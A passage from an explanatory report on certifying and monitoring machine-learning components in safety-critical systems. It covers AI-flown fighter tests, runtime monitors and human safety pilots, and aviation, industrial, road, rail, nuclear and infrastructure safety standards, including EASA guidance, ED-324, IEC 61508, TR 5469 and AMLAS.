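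Designers can give the monitor its own sensor, preferably of a different type, such as a radar altimeter alongside one that measures air pressure. They can also check the sensors for faults. A faulty navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground, so the system does not act when it detects a failure in equipment it depends on. This prevents a harmful manoeuvre but leaves the aircraft without protection against hitting the ground.

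### AI-flown fighters

The US Air Force and DARPA have put learned controllers in charge of full-size fighters:

| Tests | What the AI did | Protection | Flights | Pilot takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 to September 2023 | Flew combat manoeuvres, including dogfights with crewed F-16s | Automatic safety trips and safety pilots | 21 | None |
| X-62A, April 2026 | Flew 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet | Safety pilot | 8 | Not published |
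| Modified F-16, from summer 2026 | Controlled the aircraft's flight | Pilot with a switch to take back control | Not published | Not published |

The X-62A's safety trips act as a second, outer monitor around any that the experimenters supply. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the trips can monitor quantities such as speed, roll rate and the load on the aircraft. If one goes outside its limits, the trips switch off the experimental controller and return the aircraft to ordinary F-16 handling under a human safety pilot. The Air Force Research Laboratory says this design lets teams change an AI agent and fly it again within hours.

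The protection was necessary because the agents had learned to dogfight in billions of simulated runs with no rule against overloading the airframe, and developers added one only before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. DARPA also found some differences between the first flights and the simulations, but no major problems.

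Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, an Air Force article, presents the dogfights as proof that aircraft can use non-deterministic AI safely. In them, the X-62A came within 2,000 feet of its opponent at 1,200 miles an hour, and the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off. (Air & Space Forces Magazine says that the 21 flights came before the dogfights, while Kohler gives 21 as the total.)

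This is an impressive demonstration, but 21 flights is a small sample, and the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software between the first and last. Even if the system had stayed the same, the flights would show at 95% confidence only that a pilot needs to take over on no more than 13% of flights. Kohler's article also does not report how often the automatic trips switched the AI off, which would better measure how often the AI reached a limit.

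*AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the AI steered using live infrared sensor data in the April 2026 tests, whereas earlier tests had relied more on simulated targets. A parallel programme tested rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits their operators set.

The newest tests use F-16s from the ordinary fleet. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, reports that check flights began in June 2026 and that an AI agent took control in flight about a month later. DARPA (2026) says that engineers automated the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and that the pilot can switch between human and AI control.

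All these aircraft had a human pilot as the final backup. The tests therefore provide little evidence about an uncrewed aircraft, whose backup would have to fly it home or land it without help.

### What a monitor cannot check

A simple monitor can check an altitude against a minimum, but it cannot check whether a vehicle in a camera image is a tank or a bus. Recognising vehicles would require another learned component, with the same problems. A simple monitor could still limit the consequences of a mistake by blocking a weapon outside a permitted area or time, or near the recorded position of a hospital, but it could not detect that a vehicle inside the permitted area is a bus.

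Researchers are extending what monitors check. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing monitors focus on things such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Its framework also checks whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. Engineers can still define these properties in advance with numbers and maps.

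False alarms are another drawback. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million wrongly triggers the backup, a false alarm will occur about every 28 hours. With a controller that approaches the boundary once in 100 hours, that means between three and four false alarms for every real approach. In combat, a needless pull-up could lose the target or expose the aircraft to fire.

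The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions below doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they felt they could wait no longer. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. A wider safety margin can therefore reduce safety if it causes enough false alarms that pilots turn the system off.

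Some systems also have no safe state to fall back on. A car can stop and an aeroplane can circle, but circling uses fuel and may be deadly over enemy territory. An air defence system that holds its fire when in doubt may let a missile through. If every available action can kill someone, the monitor can no longer be simple, because it has to judge which action is least bad.

### A person as the monitor

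Developers often answer these problems by putting a person in charge of the override. People can recognise a bus and respond to situations that no engineer foresaw. But the X-62A's safety pilots had to do this job under very favourable conditions. The formation test that Hobbs and colleagues analysed would take place only in daylight and clear weather, with planned manoeuvres and no enemy. They also wanted to train the network to stay at or below the other aircraft's altitude at close range so that the safety pilot could see that aircraft. Even so, they list distraction, overload, disorientation and loss of consciousness among the hazards, and describe the safety pilot as the only non-deterministic monitor of the three.

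Reaction time limits what a human monitor can do. If a person takes two seconds to notice the drone's dive and respond, instead of half a second, the boundary has to rise from 1,350 feet to 1,650. At five seconds, it has to be 2,250 feet. An aircraft at 1,200 miles an hour covers 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, so a safety pilot in a dogfight has to act well before a collision is certain. In the 2016 incident, the student's instructor was watching from another aircraft and called three times for a recovery, the third time just as Auto GCAS acted.

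In March 2018, an Uber test car under computer control killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and looked up about one second before the impact. Uber had turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, so the driver was the only backup.

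Over-trust of this kind can cancel out improvements in the controller. Suppose the controller reaches the boundary once in 100 hours and an alert operator misses one in 100 of these events. That gives one uncontained event per 10,000 hours. If developers improve the controller so that it reaches the boundary a tenth as often, but the operator then has so little to do that they miss one event in ten, the rate stays the same. Trust can also fall too far. Hobbs and colleagues note that people tend to assume at first that machines are perfect, then lose trust quickly after an error.

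Operators will have to do more in the planned uses of these systems than they did in the tests. DARPA wants the AI to handle the dogfight while the pilot manages the wider battle, and later wants one pilot to command a team of uncrewed aircraft. A safety pilot's record on a single closely watched aircraft is weak evidence of how well either arrangement would work. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends runtime assurance as a test method and acknowledges that the department's measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are not yet mature.

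A person is more useful for slow decisions, such as confirming a target when there are minutes to spare. But a decoy that fools the classifier may also fool an operator who sees only the same infrared image. To check the classifier independently, the operator needs another source of information, such as a second sensor or a report from someone on the ground, and enough time to use it.

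## Aviation standards for machine learning

Aviation authorities are keeping their existing rules, including DO-178C, and adding a layer for the learned component. Bezzecchi and colleagues compare this layer to the one the industry added when several aircraft functions began to share a computer.

EASA is writing general guidance and then turning it into regulation, while the FAA works through individual applications. The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is drafting a technical standard that both authorities could accept.

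### EASA's W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. Requirements become more detailed down the left side until they reach code, and tests climb the right side from single units to the whole aircraft. The second issue of EASA's concept paper, 283 pages of guidance from March 2024, adds another V for data and training, which turns the drawing into a W. A developer goes through it roughly as follows:

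1. Describe the users, their tasks and the operating domain of the whole system, then derive a more detailed list of conditions for the learned component.
2. Turn that list into data requirements. Collect and label the data, check them against the requirements, and divide them into separate sets for training, for comparing versions, and for the final test.
3. Choose the network's design and the measures of performance, and train it.
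4. Test the trained network on data it has not met, including disturbed inputs, and estimate how well its performance will carry over to new ones.
5. Convert the network into a form the flight computer can run, record every change, and show that none has made it worse.
6. Test it on the flight hardware, then test the complete system against its requirements.

EASA prefers developers to base their safety case on the frozen network and to rely as little as possible on the training software. A developer who wants to argue that the training process itself reliably produces a safe network has to qualify the training tools, which means showing that they can be trusted for that purpose.

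Step 4 contains the most difficult objective, setting a numerical limit on how much worse the network could perform on new data. The classical formula gives useless limits for large networks, and EASA's MLEAP study looked for more practical methods.

Each break in the conventional chain of evidence gets a substitute:

| Conventional evidence | Substitute for a learned component |
|---|---|
| Detailed requirements for every behaviour | Data requirements, based on a list of operating conditions |
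| A trace from each requirement to code | A trace from each data requirement to the examples that meet it, and from the released network back to its data and training run |
| Review of code against requirements | Tests on separate data, with an estimate of performance on new inputs |
| Structural coverage | A check that the test data cover the operating conditions |
| Evidence that the executable program matches its design | Comparison of the trained network with the version on the flight computer |

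The weakest substitute is the one for structural coverage. In ordinary software, coverage can reveal code that serves no requirement, but a complete set of test conditions cannot reveal that a network has also learned unintended behavior. EASA partly compensates by asking for explanations and records. Engineers and investigators need enough technical information to work out why the network gave an answer, and pilots need a simpler explanation in time to act on it. The system must also record data in service so that the developer can monitor its safety and investigators can study accidents.

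### A runway-sign recogniser

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, applied the objectives of DO-178C to a system that recognises airport signs and looked for EASA's equivalents. The system's assurance level depends on how its output is used. If the system only shows signs to pilots who are also looking out of the window, a failure is minor and Level D applies. A version that warns the crew or brakes automatically when the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission needs Level C. One that guides an aircraft during autonomous taxiing needs Level A or B, depending on the type of aircraft.

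In its earlier work on Level D, the team treated the trained network as the low-level requirements, since it consists of simple arithmetic that a programmer can turn directly into code. Nobody can read requirements in that form, which did not matter at Level D but does at Level C.

For the Level C version, the team wrote requirements for the data. The images had to come from San Francisco, Boston and San Diego airports and cover four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each of distance, camera height and sideways offset. The team tagged every image with the requirements it met, and a program counted the images for each tag. One published count covers 552 images, of which 48 show snow and 96 show fog. The four weather counts add up to 480, so at least 72 images apparently have no weather tag. A reviewer can spot this kind of gap in seconds from a table of counts, but would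 probably never find it by looking through the images.

The data are also sparse. The conditions listed in the tags allow 1,296 combinations, and 552 images can cover at most 43% of them.

Dmitriev and colleagues then built two networks instead of one. They gave the networks different designs, programming languages and developers, and trained each on images from a different flight simulator. A conventional monitor compares the two outputs. If the networks identify different signs, or if their boxes around the sign overlap too little, the monitor marks the output as invalid. They argue that this arrangement allows the system as a whole to meet Level C while each network meets only Level D.

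They analysed 23 objectives that Level C adds or that needed a fresh look. They met 14 directly, covered four by testing the networks before conversion to flight code, and justified five by pointing to the two-network design. Some examples:

| Objective | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Low-level requirements exist | The trained networks |
| High-level requirements are verifiable | Colleagues' review of the written requirements, including those for data |
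| Low-level requirements comply with high-level ones | Tests of the trained networks |
| Test cases are correct | A check that the test images cover the data requirements |
| Executable code complies with low-level requirements | Tests of the networks before conversion |
| Low-level requirements trace to high-level ones | The two networks and the monitor |
| Tests cover every statement | The two networks and the monitor |

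They found two conventional objectives with no counterpart in EASA's guidance and called each a potential gap. One of these objectives requires checking that the test procedures are correct.

The last two rows of the table depend on the networks failing independently. If each network misses 5% of signs and the misses are independent, both miss the same sign 0.25% of the time, leaving the monitor with nothing to compare. That figure rises to 5% if they miss exactly the same signs, in which case the second network adds nothing. Dmitriev and colleagues report how closely the two networks' boxes agree, but not how often both miss a sign. Using different simulators and programmers should make shared misses less likely, though independently written conventional programs have also failed together more often than expected by chance. Both networks also learned from the same list of conditions, which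 includes dawn and dusk but not night.

The monitor's threshold is a different compromise. The team set it to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, and two boxes of equal size can pass with slightly less than half of each overlapping. That may be fine for a warning, where the name of the sign matters more than its exact position, but the team based the threshold on availability, not on an analysis of how much disagreement is dangerous.

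Good traceability doesn't show that the requirements suit the job either. The images show signs from 10 to 16 metres away. An aircraft taxiing at 20 knots and braking at 3 metres per second squared needs nearly 18 metres to stop, so a system that first recognised a holding-position sign at 16 metres would brake too late. The case study demonstrates a method on simulated images, and the team did not run the networks on flight hardware or seek an authority's approval. A real applicant would have to address all of these points.

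EASA might also reject the step from Level C to Level D. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow a lower level merely because a learned component is part of a larger system. Dmitriev and colleagues base the step on redundancy, which is a better reason, but an authority would still have to decide whether the two networks are different enough to justify it.

### The draft industry standard

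The committee's draft, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, follows a similar W-shaped process. It centres on the machine learning constituent, which SAE International and EUROCAE define as one or more models together with the data processing needed to run them. For the sign recogniser, that would include the code that scales each camera image to the size the network requires. It makes sense to assess the model and this code together because a small difference in scaling can change the network's output. A constituent can contain several pieces of software and hardware, or be part of a single piece.

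The draft's objectives cover the constituent's requirements and structure, data management, model design and training, validation, verification, and the transfer to ordinary software and hardware development. How much a developer must produce depends on how severe a failure would be, as in DO-178C. Before handing the model over to ordinary software development, the developer must also show that the transfer will preserve the model's performance, because nobody can check this by examining one piece of software alone.

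The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. A developer cannot use it for anything above Level C, or above the corresponding grades for air traffic systems (AL 3 and SWAL 2). It also leaves out information security and human factors, on which the committee is preparing separate reports. A developer could therefore meet every objective without any evidence about deliberate attacks, and would need to gather that evidence under other rules.

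Agreement has taken longer than the committee planned. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more from August, and the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication that June. In early December 2026, EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. It also plans a report by 30 June 2027 on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A set of worked use cases is due on the same date, so the first developers to apply the standard may not have them.

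### From guidance to European regulation

EASA cannot wait indefinitely for the standard, because the European Union's AI Act of 2024 obliges it to add the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation rules. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It says the proposal's detailed specifications for trustworthy AI should let other areas of aviation adopt the same framework later.

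In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) distinguishes four AI levels, which are separate from the assurance levels A to E. At Level 0, the AI processes information in the background. At Level 1, it assists a person who makes the decisions, and at Level 2, it can decide and act under a person's oversight. At Level 3, it may operate with little or no human intervention. An instrument that only advises pilots is Level 1, but it could still need a high assurance level if the pilots have no other way to notice its mistakes.

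The first proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* explains that it includes supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. A second proposal is meant to adapt the general framework to particular areas such as airworthiness and air traffic control. EASA planned it for 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments on the first proposal closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. The second proposal was still to come.

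In June, EASA (2026) opened a proposed third issue of its concept paper for comment. It adds guidance on reinforcement learning, Level 3 systems, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of facts and rules. According to a blog post on its opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), it also covers large language models. A developer could use an off-the-shelf model, but only where the consequences of failure are limited and after careful evaluation. A developer who buys a language model usually cannot inspect its training data, so most of the evidence in the first half of the W is missing and the developer has to rely on testing the finished product.

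For Level 3, the same post describes replacing a pilot's continuous attention with either a person who watches from a distance and intervenes when the system raises an alert, or an independent oversight system. The oversight system has the same limit as any runtime monitor, in that it will probably need learned components of its own if it has to judge a situation as a pilot would.

### The FAA's approach

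The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes the basic problem as performance achieved "by learning rather than design". It doesn't prescribe detailed certification rules. The FAA plans to use its existing processes wherever they work, start with low-criticality functions, gain experience in areas such as drones and cargo flights, and rely on industry standards as they mature. The agency also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility must stay with the people who design the system.

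When an application raises a new question, the FAA and the applicant settle it in an issue paper, which records how the applicant will show compliance. Collins Aerospace used this route for its small network that suggests cruising altitudes. The company deliberately chose a Level D function, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. It submitted a description of the network and its operating domain, the data and training procedure, and test results, and the FAA then approved an issue paper. Darren Cofer, who wrote about the case with Bezzecchi and Fabre, works for Collins. The case sets a precedent, but it was an easy one because testers can compare the network with the algorithm it replaces, which they cannot do for a runway-sign recogniser.

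The FAA has doubts about the draft standard. It thinks the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. It wants developers to set requirements for six properties of that model and supply evidence for each:

- precision, or how closely outputs match the expected ones in the data
- behaviour inside and outside the operating domain
- expected error in use
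- statistical confidence in the output
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- completeness of the data across the range of valid inputs

A good argument for this is that a careful process can still produce a bad network. But an assessor cannot judge the last property from the finished network. A test set containing only clear-weather images would give excellent figures for precision and expected error, and only the records of how people chose and collected the images would show what was missing. An assessor using the FAA's list therefore still needs much of the process evidence in the draft, at least for data.

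If the two authorities require different evidence, manufacturers may have to certify the same component twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear this could make some uses unaffordable. In June 2026 the agencies announced that their leaders would hold regular reviews to track certification routes and cockpit automation, according to *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026).

### Is Level C too low a ceiling?

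The limit at Level C excludes many of the uses that attract people to machine learning. Autonomous taxiing needs Level A or B, as would much of what a large airliner requires to fly with one pilot or none. EASA likewise will not at first accept learned components that contain Level A or B software or hardware. Many useful functions are still allowed, such as helping a search-and-rescue crew spot casualties or warning mechanics of a failing part, but these mostly add to what people already do.

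The committee set the limit out of caution about a new technology, and it has no agreed guidance for the higher levels. The amount of testing required supports that caution. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a Level C runway detector that is allowed to fail at most once in 10,000 approaches. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure, which is a large but feasible test programme. Showing that a system meets the general failure limits per flight hour would take 300,000 failure-free hours at Level C, 30 million at Level B and 3 billion at Level A. The committee's limit is therefore close to the point where developers can no longer test the failure rate directly.

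Conventional software goes beyond that point partly by meeting stricter structural coverage requirements. The equivalent measures for neural networks have a poor record of finding faults, so the committee has no comparable requirement to add.

Evidence from service would accumulate slowly. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would log 30 million hours in ten years. If the component never failed and never changed, that would be enough for Level B, but Level A would take a thousand years.

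EASA is considering relaxing the requirement for systems with a proven overall safety benefit. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, its new concept paper would let such a system drop one assurance level, except where a failure could be catastrophic. A Level B function might then qualify as Level C. I think the idea is reasonable, since a rule that counts only the harm from failures can block a device that prevents more accidents than it causes. But the benefit must be shown before approval, when there is least evidence for it. EASA would allow trials alongside normal operations to collect data. These could show how often the system would have been right without letting it act.

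Designers can also pair a Level C network with a Level A runtime monitor, but no simple monitor can check whether the network read a sign correctly.

The limit in the first issue of ED-324 is harder to defend for functions with a complete specification. A wrong collision-avoidance advisory could be catastrophic, but the Safety Nets of Christensen and colleagues reproduce the original table at every entry, which removes much of the uncertainty that justifies the limit. The standard would still exclude such a system, as it excludes a camera that steers an airliner, because the limit depends on how severe a failure would be, regardless of how much the developer can prove.

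## Standards for power, industry, rail and road

Most safety standards for factories, chemical plants, railways and power stations derive from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. Its current edition dates from 2010, before neural networks could reliably find people in photographs. Committees have since had to decide whether to fit learned components into these standards, write new standards for them, or keep them out of safety functions.

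### How IEC 61508 treats AI

The software part of IEC 61508 has tables that rate development techniques as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended at each safety integrity level (SIL). The table on software architecture includes AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that the standard does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, because AI can make software harder to understand, predict and test against its requirements. *AI at work* (2021) notes that the rating for AI is neutral at SIL 1.

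This row's full title is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", so it covers AI that corrects faults in a running system, not a network that detects people near a machine. Engineers often read the row as a ban on AI, but a developer can still use a technique marked "not recommended" by justifying it in writing and getting the assessor's agreement.

The other tables are a bigger obstacle, because they assume that people wrote the software. In January 2024 the international standards bodies published ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report usually known by its number, TR 5469. India adopted it unchanged in Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). An annex goes through the techniques in IEC 61508 and often separates the general software that runs a network from the trained model:

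| Technique | Software that runs the network | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing safety requirements to software | Works as usual | Sometimes difficult, because nobody can list every way a pedestrian might appear |
| Coding standards | Work as usual | Very difficult to apply |
| Complete structural coverage | Works as usual | Possible for the code that describes the model, but less informative |
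| Limits on module size | Count lines of code | Count neurons, connections or layers instead |

TR 5469 also identifies a problem with treating hazards one at a time. In conventional software, engineers can usually give each hazard its own safeguard and test it separately. But if they retrain a neural network with added images of wheelchair users, it may get worse at detecting cyclists, so they have to check all the hazards again after dealing with one.

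### Sorting AI by its role and by the available methods

TR 5469 proposes a classification that combines the AI's role in safety with how well existing methods can assure it. The role determines the usage level:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and able to make decisions automatically | Detecting people so that a robot stops |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but unable to make decisions automatically | Diagnosing faults |
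| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | Helping to design an automatic shutdown |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | Helping to design a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Controlling a process, and so changing how often the safety system has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Running in an isolated part of a computer |

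A component's class depends on the methods available to assure it. Existing standards are enough for Class I, such as a simple linear formula whose few parameters an engineer can check. They leave gaps for Class II, but the developer can fill these with other methods, such as statistical tests and checks on the data. For Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. One component can contain elements of several classes. For example, a neural network may be Class II or III while the C++ library that runs it is Class I.

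TR 5469 provides no way to use Class III technology at levels A1 to C. Any class is acceptable at level D because the safety function does not depend on the AI. Only level D systems may keep learning after deployment.

One worked example is a warehouse robot that carries materials. A network estimates distances from camera images, and conventional software stops the motors if something is too close. The network is at level A1, and TR 5469 puts it in Class II because the developer can name methods for each property the network needs. The testing methods include defining a correct output, measuring errors in single images and in sequences, and deciding in advance when to stop testing.

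However, naming a method does not show that it provides enough evidence. TR 5469 gives no numerical test for the boundary between Class II and Class III, so two competent assessors could put the same network in different classes. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a comment on TR 5469, calls it an open question how to verify and validate learned subsystems in safety-critical uses.

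### The rules still in draft

TR 5469 is advisory, and a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is turning it into a three-part technical specification, TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the first part as requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. The second part gives guidance and the third gives examples. Comments on a committee draft of the third part closed in April 2026, according to ISS's *Artificial intelligence*. In October, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) still described the specification as under development.

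The timing of TS 22440 matters because the next edition of IEC 61508 will rely on it. The draft of the software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), limits its requirements on AI to references to outside guidance. The scope of the general part, published by BSI, the British standards body, covers Class I software, and Class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It does not cover Class III software, although safety integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs it.

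The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the new edition of IEC 61508 as expected in early 2027. Unless TS 22440 is finished by then, the new edition will refer developers of Class II components to an unfinished document.

### Road vehicles: adding standards

ISO 26262, which dates from 2011, is the car industry's version of IEC 61508. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* identifies it as the only safety standard its authors knew of that allowed AI, and only because the standard did not mention AI. ISO 26262 deals with hazards that arise from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a coding error, but a learned detector can also cause an accident when nothing has malfunctioned.

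For example, the software in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 worked as designed, but the design was inadequate. US investigators found that as she pushed a bicycle across the road, the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to predict her path. Its designers had also made no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

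Such failures can be far more frequent than the ones ISO 26262 covers. At its strictest level, the standard targets less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. If a detector with no hardware fault misses an obstacle in low sun once every 10,000 hours, it fails 10,000 times as often as hardware at that limit.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers this gap. Developers look for scenarios in which the system's abilities fall short, then improve the system or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. They also use road tests, simulation and monitoring in service to search for hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of. This can reduce the number of unknown hazards, but it can't show that none remain.

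ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends road-vehicle safety standards to learned components. Under it, developers derive a component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, specify and check the component's data, analyse the causes of its errors, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster and with less agreement than a full standard. In February 2026, ISO (2026) listed proposals for two new documents in the same series, on definitions and general requirements.

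The road approach allows innovation, since no level of severity automatically excludes AI. But the developer has to justify how much testing is enough, so two carmakers could follow all three documents and accept very different error rates for the same kind of detector.

### Rail and nuclear power: keeping AI at a distance

Europe's rail software standard, EN 50716, has a table of techniques much like the one in IEC 61508. It makes no recommendation for or against AI and machine learning in "Basic Integrity" software, the grade below SIL 1, and is more restrictive for higher grades. The standards body CENELEC circulated a draft amendment for comment in April 2026. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces part of the draft and gives a planned publication date of April 2027.

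The amendment would add guidance but no new technical requirements. It lists four challenges that nobody can yet be confident of solving, even with techniques now under development:

- collecting training data that are accurate and complete enough
- verifying a trained network whose structure people cannot analyse
- showing that the network has learned the right function
- coping with adversarial attacks and with networks that learn correlations instead of causes

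Much of the new guidance concerns AI tools that help engineers write requirements, code and tests. Under the draft, the restrictive table does not directly apply to these tools. But engineers should record the version of each tool and its model, because a cloud service may change and later produce different code.

This caution is easier for railways than for the car industry. Engineers can fully specify the logic that stops two trains from entering the same section of track, so they don't need machine learning for it. The caution will be harder to maintain if railways want driverless trains on open lines, where a camera may have to recognise a fallen tree or a person on the track.

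Nuclear regulators also keep AI away from the most critical functions. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* lists IEC 60880, which covers the most safety-critical nuclear software, among the standards that exclude AI at high integrity levels. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report to the British regulator ONR, found great potential in other uses, such as robots that clean up old sites and software that warns operators when safety systems may be under stress.

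In September 2024 the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper on developing AI for nuclear uses. They advise developers to start from existing nuclear safety and security standards, although these were not written with AI in mind. They say the level of scrutiny should depend on how much harm a failure could do and how much autonomy the AI has. Because it is so hard to estimate how likely an AI component is to fail, the regulators want the rest of the system to limit the consequences of a failure.

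The paper sets principles but no acceptance criteria. A review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later that year found gaps in the agency's existing guidance, such as passages that assume a person will carry out an action. IEC's *Nuclear facilities* (2023) had already proposed a structure for a set of nuclear AI standards, but a developer cannot show compliance with a proposed structure.

### Arguing that one system is safe

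A developer can also argue the safety of each system individually instead of following a table of techniques. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends this for machine learning, on the grounds that a simple rule linking each integrity level to a list of measures can hardly work. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, requires a safety case. It lists many hazards and mistakes to consider, and calls for independent assessment and for measurements in service that could show the argument is wrong. Its preface warns that conformance does not guarantee a safe vehicle.

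Researchers at the University of York published a method for the learned part of such an argument in 2021, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). It has six stages, each with a template for the argument and a list of evidence. Applied to the warehouse robot, with invented figures, they might support the claim that the robot stops before hitting anyone:

1. **Scope.** At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels 1.2 metres while reacting and braking. The system must therefore detect a person at least 2 metres away, and the hazard analysis allows one miss in 1,000 approaches.
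2. **Requirements.** The network must estimate the distance to any part of a person to within 20 centimetres, in every light level found in the warehouse, whether the person is standing, kneeling or carrying boxes.
3. **Data.** The developer shows that the training images and a separate set of test images cover these conditions.
4. **Learning.** The developer records why the team chose this network and these training settings.
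5. **Verification.** Testers measure the errors on the separate images in each condition.
6. **Deployment.** The team installs the network on the robot, which approaches people 3,000 times without missing one.

The last piece of evidence appears to support the limit at 95% confidence, but it does so only if the approaches are independent. If ten volunteers took part in 300 approaches each, and results for the same volunteer have a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 approaches provide about as much evidence as 97 independent ones. That would support a limit no lower than one miss in 32. A reviewer should ask how many of the volunteers knelt, and also who they were, which would reveal that the approaches were not independent.

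The Nimrod Review describes a case in which nobody asked such questions. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in flight, probably because fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people aboard died. The year before, BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft, which should have identified the danger. The defence ministry was the customer, and the company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

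Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and the customer accepted the work without properly examining it.

A developer using AMLAS could repeat all of these mistakes. A team may be as confident in a network that scores 99.9% on its test set as others were in an aircraft that had flown for 30 years, and it can fill in templates without looking for reasons why a claim might be false. UL 4600 protects better against this because its lists make known types of hazard harder to overlook, and measurements in service can expose a bad assumption. But QinetiQ's role on the Nimrod shows that an independent adviser is not enough if the adviser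 does not challenge the work.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, with more involvement from the people who operate the equipment. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to draw attention to what could go wrong. A risk case for a learned component might begin with the conditions in which the network performs worst.

### Advice and law for infrastructure operators

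Many operators of power grids, waterworks and pipelines will buy AI instead of developing it. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from six other countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Its four principles are to understand the technology, decide whether the use justifies the risk, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

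The agencies advise operators to ask suppliers where a product contains AI and whether the operator can switch it off. Operators should preferably send data out of the control network to the AI, without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. Staff need to keep the skills to run the plant by hand, and people remain responsible for safety. The agencies strongly advise against letting language models make safety decisions.

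This guidance is voluntary and mainly concerns security. It sets no failure rates and does not specify how many tests a learned controller should pass.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The law requires the provider to manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records, and design the system for human oversight and for suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The operator must assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the provider must report it within two days.

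For these infrastructure systems, the provider normally assesses its own compliance without approval from an outside body, which is a much weaker check than aviation certification. Separate EU laws cover cars, trains and aircraft, and those laws will take the Act's requirements into account.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the supporting technical standards were late. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, moving the date to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product safety laws. Infrastructure systems on the market before 2 December 2027 are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

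### A learned controller for a power station boiler

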